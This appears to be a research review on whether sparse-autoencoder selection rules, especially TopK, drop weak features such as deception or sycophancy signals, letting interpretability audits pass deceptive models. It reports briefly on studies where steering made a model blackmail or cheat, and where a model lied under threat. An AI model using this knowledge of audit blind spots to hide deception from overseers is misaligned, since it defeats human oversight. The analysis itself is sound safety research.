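# Can competitive sparse coding suppress weak but safety-relevant features of a model?

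## What is competitive sparse coding, and what counts as a weak feature?

Sparse coding describes each piece of data using a few elements from a large set. It began as a theory of how the brain's visual system represents images. Researchers now apply it to large language models, mostly through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that a person may be able to interpret one at a time. The coding is competitive when an element is kept or dropped depending on how strong the others are. On each input, the method keeps the strongest few elements and sets the rest to zero.

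The resulting short list makes the method useful, but it also raises a worry about safety audits. A sign of deception, or of sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear), could be a weak part of the model's activity and still change its answer. If the list regularly leaves out weak features, an auditor could read it, find nothing wrong and pass a model that deceives people. Whether this happens depends partly on how a feature is weak, because different kinds of weakness have different consequences.

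### Activations, features and superposition

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is the *activation*. Single entries of the vector rarely mean much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with directions instead. A *feature*, such as a reference to one famous person, has a direction $w_i$ in the space of activations, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input:

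$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The number $f_i$ is the feature's coefficient, and it is zero when the feature is absent.

An experiment in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. A vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, added together, came close to its activations for a picture containing both. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists exceptions to the idea in which a model arranges days or months around a circle, which takes up a plane rather than a single direction.

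A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, the networks stored more than two by using directions that overlapped. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. It causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the slight presence of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

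Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, in which two on/off features share a single dimension and the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. If only one feature is present, the sign of the activation shows which. If both are present, they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither is present. When each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, both are present on only 1 in 10,000, so a network loses very little by putting rare features in the same dimension.

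### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers use an SAE to recover the terms from the sum. They don't know the feature directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them from a large collection of activations. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) describes the version called TopK.

The encoder comes first. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$ from the activation $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{enc}$, which has one row for each *latent*, or unit of the SAE. Each latent thereby gets a score. The selection rule then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

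$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from what survives. Each latent has a direction of its own, a column of the matrix $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the surviving scores:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

The set of directions is the *dictionary*. The part of the activation the decoder fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the *reconstruction residual*. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make its squared length, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, small on average. The loss has no term for whether a latent means anything to a person or for how the model later uses the activation.

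Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and their scaling experiments used values of $k$ from 32 to 512. At $k = 128$, a dictionary of that size keeps only one latent in 125,000 on each token. The average number of active latents per input is called L0, and under TopK it equals $k$.

Earlier SAEs achieved sparsity with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the summed strength of the latents. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK because it fixes the number of active latents directly, whereas the L1 penalty shrinks every latent, including those that should be large. They also say TopK makes latents easier to interpret by "effectively clamping small activations to zero", but this clamping is a concern for anyone looking for a faint signal.

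After an SAE is trained, someone has to work out what its latents stand for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure, which is to show a language model texts on which a latent is strongly active alongside texts on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. The model's answer becomes the latent's label. An auditor then normally reads a list of the latents active on some input, with a label and a strength for each.

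### Winner-take-all, from vision to language models

TopK belongs to an old family of winner-take-all rules. In the simplest, only the unit with the largest input stays on. *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) generalised this to the K largest. Maass, in *Neural Computation with Winner-Take-All as the only Nonlinear Operation*, specifies that a unit outputs 1 if and only if at most $k-1$ of the other inputs exceed its own. TopK selects units in the same way but outputs their scores instead of 1. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents score 9, 7 and 3. TopK sets the third latent to zero. If the second latent's score falls to 2 on the next token, TopK keeps the third, even though its score is still 3.

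*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, on five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, setting one feature at an earlier layer to zero changed which latents were selected downstream in 74 to 89% of cases. When a latent entered or left the selected set, its coefficient typically moved between 5.7 and 10.1 times as far as its underlying score, because a small shift across the cutoff turns a sizeable coefficient into zero or the reverse. Deleting a feature outright is a crude intervention, and shrinking it by a tenth changed the selection in only 19 to 25% of cases.

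This kind of sparse coding comes from vision science. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a system of 144 elements on small patches of natural scenes. It minimised the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity, and the elements came to resemble the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex. They contrasted it with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much variance they explain. In natural scenes the coarsest patterns hold most of the variance, so the leading components alone give a blurry image. Sparse coding was partly a way to avoid ranking by variance, although it still minimised squared error. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the method to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the situation superposition creates.

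The competition in their model is gentler than in TopK. As each unit's activity settles over time, the other units reduce it in proportion to how much their patterns overlap with its own, so units with no overlap do not suppress each other. Under TopK, every latent competes with every other for the same $k$ places, whether or not their directions overlap.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the hard cut, which keeps only the $k$ largest units on each input. Makhzani and Frey objected that earlier methods made each unit rarely active over the whole dataset without guaranteeing a sparse description of any single input, which the hard cut does guarantee. Their next paper, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), instead made inputs compete for each unit, by keeping that unit's largest responses across a batch. Every unit then learned from every batch, and with the right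 quota of responses per unit they obtained what they call "rare but useful features". Gao and colleagues built on the 2013 rule, in which units compete, and Peng and colleagues describe TopK as a common architecture in recent work.

### What "weak" can mean

People call a feature weak for at least three reasons: its coefficient is small on the inputs where it is present, it accounts for a small share of the variance of the activations over the whole dataset, or it is rare. An on/off feature with coefficient $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a direction of length one, contributes variance $a^2 p(1-p)$. Variance therefore depends on both strength and frequency, and a feature can be weak by one measure and ordinary by the others.

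In an invented model, 1,000 ordinary features each occur on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of 5. They occur independently and their directions don't overlap. A typical token has about ten of them. Another feature occurs on half of all tokens with a coefficient of 1. Its variance is 0.25, the same as each ordinary feature's to two decimal places, but it is only a fifth as strong when present. If the dictionary is perfect, with one latent per feature and scores equal to the true coefficients, then TopK with $k = 10$ drops this weaker feature whenever ten or more ordinary ones are present. That happens on 54% of the tokens where the weaker feature occurs.

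A feature with a coefficient of 6 on one token in 100,000 is in the opposite position. It outranks everything else in the model, so TopK always keeps it if a latent for it exists. But training may never produce that latent, because the feature's variance is about one seven-hundredth of an ordinary feature's, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the average error.

A *weak feature*, strictly defined, accounts for little of the activation's size or variance when it is present. A *rare feature* is present on few inputs, whatever its strength. The feature with coefficient 1 is weak and common, and the one with coefficient 6 is strong and rare.

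Neither property determines whether the feature matters. A feature is *decision-relevant* if removing or changing it alters what the model does, which can only be tested by intervening and observing the output. Elhage and colleagues similarly separate a feature's importance from its size in their toy models. Every feature, when present, takes a value from the same range, and a separate importance weight sets how much errors on that feature add to the loss. The TopK loss has no such weight. As Shi and colleagues point out, squared reconstruction error weights a direction by its variance, which can differ from its effect on the model's behaviour.

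### How a feature goes missing

A dictionary may lack a feature because the model doesn't represent it. The toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other ten. Failing to recover those ten is not a fault in the dictionary. When the model does represent a feature, an auditor can still miss it in four ways.

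The feature can go unselected even though the dictionary has a latent for it. That latent may work well on other inputs, but on this one $k$ other latents score higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) looks for such cases by comparing a text with its paraphrase. It counts latents that fall below the cutoff separately from those that stay in the top $k$ with a score of zero or less, which are inactive for reasons unrelated to competition.

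The dictionary may also never have learned the feature, in which case none of its directions corresponds to it. Training can leave much of a dictionary unused; Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were *dead*, meaning that they had stopped activating. Preventing dead latents doesn't guarantee a latent for any particular feature, so the dictionary can still lack the one an auditor needs.

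One latent can also represent two features that tend to occur together. In *absorption*, a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there. For example, a latent for words beginning with S can be inactive on "short" because the latent for that word also represents its initial letter.

Finally, the dictionary may have found the feature and the latent may be active, but nobody recognises it because the label is wrong or too vague. Labels based on a latent's strongest examples may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. The annotators found one in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of sentences.

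An auditor who reads only the active latents would notice none of this. A latent that lost selection has a value of zero, just like a latent whose feature is absent. A feature without a latent has no entry in the list. A mixed feature appears under another feature's name, and an unrecognised one appears under a label that gives the auditor no reason to look closer. The residual, which the list leaves out, can contain traces of features that lost selection or never got a latent. Absorption may leave no trace there. Shi and colleagues describe a two-latent construction in which the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one is active, yet the reconstruction stays exact, so the residual is always zero.

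## Can a feature that drives behaviour be weak in the activations?

A network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for only a small share of its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found this in small networks, where they knew exactly which features the network had to compute. It is much less certain whether this happens with deception or sycophancy in a large language model, partly because hardly anyone has measured how strong those signals are.

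### An easy feature and a hard one

Their simplest network is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers. It receives 32 bits and answers two yes/no questions about them. The easy question is whether one particular bit is on. The hard question is whether an odd number of four other bits are on (their sum modulo 2). Knowing only three of those four bits doesn't help. The remaining 27 bits are noise.

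After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on inputs it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network reads off both answers. For each feature they fitted a linear regression that predicts the layer's activation from the feature's value alone, and they calculated how much of the variance it explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) - W_f f(I) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) \rVert^2}$$

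Here $\phi(I)$ is the activation for input $I$ minus the average activation, $f(I)$ is the feature's value, and $W_f$ contains the regression weights. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

That is a tenfold gap in variance, but variance grows with the square of a coefficient and each feature is on for half of the inputs, so the coefficients differ by a factor of only about 3.2. By the same arithmetic, the hard feature's coefficient is about 22% of the typical length of $\phi$. That would be a strong signal in a language model, since a hundred equally strong features at right angles to each other would each have a coefficient of only 10% of the total length. The experiment is good evidence that a feature's strength in the activations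 need not match how much the model uses it, but weaker evidence that a very faint feature can drive behaviour.

### What makes the hard feature weaker

Learning order is part of the cause. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

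Complexity accounts for much of the rest. A network can compute a nonlinear feature through various intermediate combinations of bits, and a regression on the final answer misses the activity from those intermediate steps. The researchers therefore ran a second regression on every possible combination of the relevant bits. The gap vanished if the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained if it had learned both features together. So some of the variance missed by the first regression was present, but spread over patterns that don't line up with the answer.

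They also varied how common the features were. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This result is harder to interpret than the others. An on/off feature present in 10% of examples has only 36% of the variance of one present in 50%, even with the same coefficient, so the comparison doesn't show that the rare features were weaker when present.

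The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Fully trained MLPs slightly favoured the hard feature when they were trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser. In some image networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, the pattern depended on the layer. For a task on nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but a much simpler feature explained the most just before the output.

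Deception plausibly resembles the hard feature, because recognising it requires comparing what a model says with what it has reason to believe. This is an inference from networks that classify bits and brackets, since none of these experiments trained a model to deceive.

### How a small signal controls an output

The last layer computes each answer as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If the hard feature's coefficient is 3.2 times smaller than the easy one's, weights 3.2 times larger along its direction let it influence its answer as much as the easy feature influences its own. Those weights also multiply any noise along that direction, so the network is limited by the feature's size relative to that noise. If the coefficient is either 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, noise will flip the sign in fewer than one case in a million, however large the activation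 is in other directions.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network used both directions. They took the difference between the activations their regression predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then pushed the activations by adding or subtracting multiples of that difference. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every input without changing the other answer, unless the push was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller push, as expected if larger weights make up for a smaller coefficient.

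When the researchers kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. The researchers expect a similar bias in SAEs because of the squared-error loss. Ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem, though. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up, all but two dimensions of this layer have no effect on the two answers, so a method that treated every direction equally would mostly pick up noise.

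In another experiment, they trained a new classifier on the finished network's activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifier relied mainly on the easy one. This suggests that a weak feature is most likely to control an output when no stronger feature could be used instead.

Language models also depend on low-variance directions, at least collectively. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping the top eight principal components preserved about 95% of the variance, yet perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145. That last test removed 512 dimensions at once, so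 it doesn't show whether any single one mattered. Salfati explains the result by defining importance as variance times sensitivity, but also reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across dimensions. If so, importance would be just as concentrated as variance, so the explanation seems incomplete.

### When small changes have little effect

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no such plateau. For comparison, adding a feature at right angles to an activation, with a coefficient equal to a tenth of the activation's length, rotates the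 activation by about 6°.

Their tentative explanation is error correction. A network that computes with features in superposition has to stop the interference between them from building up. If it does this by suppressing small values, it could also suppress a real feature that is weak. That feature would then have no effect on the model's decisions, so an auditor would lose little by missing it.

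Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase with "in" instead of "very", the output stayed nearly constant except for a jump partway. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models didn't have them. Gemma was an exception among the trained models. Between similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the activation. So a small difference in the activation can still affect the output, even inside a stable region.

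Plateaus also have edges, where the output changes sharply. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus through GPT-2 Large and found that they form gradually, with each layer flattening the plateau and sharpening the jump at its edge. The MLP blocks cause the plateaus, which disappeared when they held the output of those blocks constant. The blocks respond little to changes on a plateau and strongly to changes at its edge. A weak feature might therefore do nothing on most inputs and still change the result on an input that is already close to the edge. If the feature first appears late in the model, its effect also passes through fewer layers.

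The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Heimersheim and Mendel initially found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random one. Heimersheim became less confident in this after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline.

The newest test compares a push along one candidate feature direction with a push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built the candidates from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They modelled the response to a push with components $v_1$ and $v_2$ as a function of

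$$w_1 |v_1|^p + w_2 |v_2|^p$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe how sensitive the model is to each direction. If $p = 2$, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as a pure direction, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. The median for the candidate features was 2.3, against about 2 for random directions and principal components, and the candidates stayed above 2 in all six models.

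This supports the idea that models respond more readily to real features than to noise, but the effect is modest. With $p = 2.3$ and two equally sensitive directions, a mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure push to have the same effect. If the formula extends to an even mixture of a hundred directions, the mixture has to be about 35% larger. Sensitivity varied much more between individual directions, by a factor of up to 70. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested SAE latents, but only the 33 most active ones, so their result provides little evidence about weak features.

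These plateau studies and the experiments on easy and hard features mostly describe different situations. A random push moves an activation in a way the model was not trained to handle, whereas the parity feature had weights dedicated to reading it. The plateau studies also measure the overall change in the output or in a late layer, and a feature that changed one decision might barely affect that measurement. For example, in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models answered simple comprehension questions perfectly until the noise in their activations passed a threshold. Below that threshold, they could still tell which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, so noise that did not affect one answer was enough to determine another.

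Not all models damp disturbances, either. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) traced the effects of typos and similar errors through a range of models. In some, the middle layers absorbed the disturbance, but in others it kept growing towards the output. Within a model family, this growth was stronger in larger models.

### How large are the directions that matter for safety?

The worry about audits depends on the assumption that the signals for features such as deception are weak. One could check this by measuring the activation's component along the deception direction, on both ordinary and deceptive inputs, and comparing it with the activation's length or total variance. There seem to be no published measurements like this for deception, sycophancy or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

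Researchers often calculate the direction and then discard its size. A common method averages the difference in activations between two sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) obtains its directions this way and then normalises them. The size is also lost in Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which covers sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility and four other behaviours. Raj notes that the raw differences vary in length between behaviours and layers, and rescales them all to the average for their layer. He then reports the strength of each intervention as

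$$\eta = |\alpha| \, \frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier he applies, $m_\ell$ is that average length and $r_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at layer $\ell$. This makes interventions comparable, but $\eta$ describes how hard Raj pushed. It doesn't give the strength of sycophancy when a model flatters someone unprompted. Many papers don't go even that far. As *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out, they usually report steering strength in raw units, which aren't comparable between models because activations get longer as models grow.

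Refusal is the best-measured case, and its signal is strong. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B factual questions and compared the ones it declined to answer with the ones it got wrong. A classifier using only the top two principal components told them apart 86.9% of the time, against 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". In the last layer, the difference between the two group averages lay almost entirely within the plane of the top two components. But the direction that best separated individual cases was 63° from that difference, and much less of it lay in the plane. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not on safety grounds. Kazei also wrote many of the questions to provoke refusals, so refusal would probably account for less of the variance in ordinary text.

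For other behaviours the evidence is less direct. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests have more of their variance in a single leading component, while over-refusals need many more components to reach 80% of the variance. This measures how refusals vary, not how much refusing contributes to an activation. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) plots activations from a model lying under threat, along with ordinary ones, on their top two principal components. The two conditions used different prompt templates, so any separation may come from the wording. *Rift* (2026) reports that the hidden states of deceptive runs in two small GPT-2 models had a rank 2.1 to 2.3 times higher than those of runs giving the same wrong answers without deception. Rank counts the independent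 directions the states occupy, which doesn't show whether a signal is strong or weak.

At least one study shows that directions outside the high-variance part of the activations can change behaviour that matters for safety. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. From each direction they removed the top principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of the variance. Adding the "desperate" direction still made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to cheat on tasks. But these interventions can be large. In a test of the model's preferences, the researchers added directions at half the average length of an activation. The steering results also don't show how strongly "desperate" is active when a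 model resorts to blackmail without steering.

### Signals that sit in a few tokens

A feature may also look weak because researchers average it over too many tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each text token or image patch by how far its activation pointed along a concept's direction. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that contained a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. Most images with the concept had at least one patch above that threshold, so the reliable part of the signal was in a few very high scores.

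Relying on those scores improved detection by up to 14 points on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Including scores beyond the top 5 to 10% made detection worse. On a dataset of emotions in text, the highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the average over all tokens and 0.21 for the last token.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can produce this pattern. Goldberg and colleagues analyse an idealised attention head that reads a concept's direction and writes back along it. If two tokens' scores differ by $\Delta$ at one layer, the difference at the next is

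$$\Delta' = (1 + \lambda \gamma \bar{V})\,\Delta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths with which the head reads and writes the concept, and $\bar{V}$ is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. The factor in brackets is always greater than one. If it stayed at 1.2, ten such layers would multiply a difference by about six. Differences between tokens that already score highly tend to grow fastest, until attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences level out.

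The concepts in these tests included objects, surfaces and emotions. It appears that no one has tested whether signs of deception also peak on a few tokens. If they do, competition is less likely to suppress them than their average strength suggests, because a feature that loses selection on most tokens could still win on the few where it peaks. An auditor would have to look at those tokens.

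## When does a selection rule drop a weak feature that is present?

Even a feature that peaks on a few tokens must pass the selection rule on those tokens. Some rules compare a latent's score with those of other latents on the same input, and others compare it with a fixed number. The difference is easiest to see with a perfect dictionary, which has one latent per feature, orthogonal directions of length one, and scores equal to the true coefficients $c_i$. With such a dictionary, only the selection rule can cause a feature that is present to be dropped.

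### The rules for a perfect dictionary

When the directions are at right angles, the squared error splits into one term per latent:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the value that the rule gives to latent $i$. Setting a latent to zero adds $c_i^2$ to the error. If only $k$ latents may be active, the error is therefore smallest when they are the $k$ largest, and TopK keeps exactly those:

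$$z_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if fewer than } k \text{ other coefficients exceed } c_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L1 penalty adds a cost of $2\lambda z_i$ for each latent, and $z_i$ can't be negative. The slope of the combined cost is $2(z_i - c_i) + 2\lambda$, which is zero at $z_i = c_i - \lambda$. If $c_i$ is smaller than $\lambda$, that value would be negative, so the best choice is zero:

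$$z_i = \max(c_i - \lambda,\ 0)$$

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent's coefficient, so weak features lose proportionally more. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a coefficient of 9 loses 6% and a coefficient of 1 loses half. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this shrinkage in its toy model by refitting the coefficients while keeping the same latents active. The refit raised the coefficients by 22.5% in the L1 dictionary and left them almost unchanged in the TopK dictionary. The forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* calls this shrinkage "feature suppression".

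JumpReLU compares each latent with a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own and leaves the survivors at full size:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } c_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these thresholds with the same penalty $\mu$ for every active latent, whatever its size. Keeping a latent adds $\mu$ to the loss and dropping it adds $c_i^2$, so the two are equal at $c_i = \sqrt{\mu}$. In a perfect dictionary, every latent would have the same best threshold, so separate thresholds are useful only when the scores are imperfect.

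BatchTopK makes inputs compete with each other. It keeps the $nk$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input can have many active latents and another only a few. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) examined a dictionary in which the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Inputs compete only during training. An auditor who uses the finished dictionary applies a single fixed threshold to all latents, equal to the smallest score kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

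The three hard rules can all be described as penalizing each active latent. JumpReLU uses one penalty for the whole dataset. TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for each input, at the level that leaves $k$ latents active, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for each batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) formally derives this difference between TopK and BatchTopK.

### One input under each rule

Suppose an activation has coefficients 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1, and $k$ is 4. The squared norm is $81 + 49 + 25 + 16 + 1 = 172$. TopK drops the last coefficient and still reconstructs 171/172, or 99.4%, of the squared norm.

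If a later part of the model weights the last direction of this activation by 12 and each of the others by 0.5, its output is $0.5 \times 25 + 12 \times 1 = 24.5$. The feature that TopK dropped contributes 12 of that, or 49%.

| Rule | Values after selection | Squared norm rebuilt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 9, 7, 5, 4, 1 | 100% | 24.5 |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 9, 7, 5, 4, 0 | 99.4% | 12.5 |
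| L1, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 7.5, 5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 94.2% | 9.5 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 9, 7, 5, 4, 1 | 100% | 24.5 |

L1 does worst because it loses the weak feature and also shrinks the other four. JumpReLU does best, but only because its thresholds are low. With thresholds of 1.5, it would give the same result as TopK. JumpReLU also uses five latents while TopK uses four, and TopK with $k = 5$ would have kept all five features.

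The example is deliberately extreme, since the readout weights the weak direction 24 times as heavily as the others. In the parity network of the previous section, the weights on the weak feature only had to be about 3.2 times larger. With that ratio here, the dropped feature would have supplied 11% of the output. The reconstruction keeps 99.4% of the squared norm, but this figure makes it look better than it is, because the missing piece is 7.6% as long as the whole activation.

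TopK would keep the weak feature if the one with coefficient 4 were absent, whereas JumpReLU's decision does not depend on the other latents. If every coefficient shrinks to 40% of its size, TopK still selects the same four latents, but JumpReLU drops the weak feature because its coefficient is now 0.4, which is below the threshold.

Under BatchTopK, whether the weak feature is kept depends on the other activations in the batch. With one other activation, the rule keeps the eight largest coefficients across the two. If that activation has only three features, all five coefficients in the example are kept. If it has five coefficients of 6 or more, the example loses both its 4 and its 1.

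*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences geometrically. In the paper's account, an SAE encoder computes the scores and then projects them, or moves them to the nearest point in a set of permitted codes. For a plain ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, the set contains every code without negative entries. TopK permits only those codes that also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto the corners of a cube, which makes the on/off decisions. "Nearest" refers to squared distance between scores, so the readout's weight of 12 does not affect any of these projections.

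The set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active within a group of pyramid-shaped regions, because its selection depends on the activation's direction and not its length. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. They cite refusal as a safety-relevant behaviour with several axes, including role-playing and hypothetical narrative. If such a concept needs six latents on a token, only $k - 6$ are left for everything else, so TopK is more likely to drop a weak feature on that token.

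These rules can also drop a strong feature, because they all discard negative scores. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that many pairs of concepts, such as "man" and "woman", are opposite ends of one direction. If a latent points towards "man", the rules set a coefficient of −8, which represents "woman", to zero. "Woman" is then lost unless the dictionary has a second latent pointing the other way.

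Both kinds of loss appear in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which looked for latents that matched a feature's direction, ignoring sign, but never activated when the feature was present. In a badly trained TopK dictionary, this happened with 17 of the 22 matched features, partly because the latents lost the competition. Good training reduced this to two of 22, at least in the small model studied, and those two losses occurred because opposite features shared a line.

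### The case for dropping small values

In a real dictionary, the directions overlap. If the encoder scores each latent along its own direction $w_i$, the score is

$$s_i = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, c_j$$

and the sum is interference from other features. Take the example again and add a latent for a feature that is absent, with an overlap of 0.2 with the strongest direction. Its score is $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, which is higher than the score of 1 for the weak feature that is really there. Raising $k$ to 5 would now give the extra place to the absent feature.

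Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the case for JumpReLU with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present, and low but often still positive when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU keeps the low positive scores. Subtracting a constant from all the scores would remove them, but would also shrink the high scores. JumpReLU's threshold removes the low scores and leaves the high ones unchanged.

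Separate thresholds can help here. In the example, a threshold of 2 for the absent feature's latent and 0.5 for the weak feature's latent would exclude the absent feature and keep the weak one. Training pushes thresholds in this direction because it raises a threshold when losing the scores just above it would do little harm to the reconstruction. Losing interference does little harm because it mostly duplicates what other latents have already rebuilt. But no threshold can separate a weak feature from interference if both produce scores in the same range.

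A better encoder could separate some of them. Zhu and colleagues show that the standard SAE encoder amounts to only the first step of an iterative method for sparse coding. That one step is enough if the directions are at right angles. Otherwise, later steps would remove much of the interference by accounting for what the active latents already explain.

### What low activations turn out to mean

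The evidence suggests that the texts producing small values share a pattern that is less clear than the one for large values but still quite meaningful. If small values were mostly interference, such a pattern should be hard to find.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU dictionaries by automatically finding short token patterns that predict when a latent will be active. The patterns predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations in TopK dictionaries as in ReLU ones, with only slightly more false positives. They take this as evidence that TopK removes spurious activations. But the method can only express very simple patterns, so a weak activation that depended on the meaning of a whole passage would also count as spurious. Activations that signal deception might well be of this kind.

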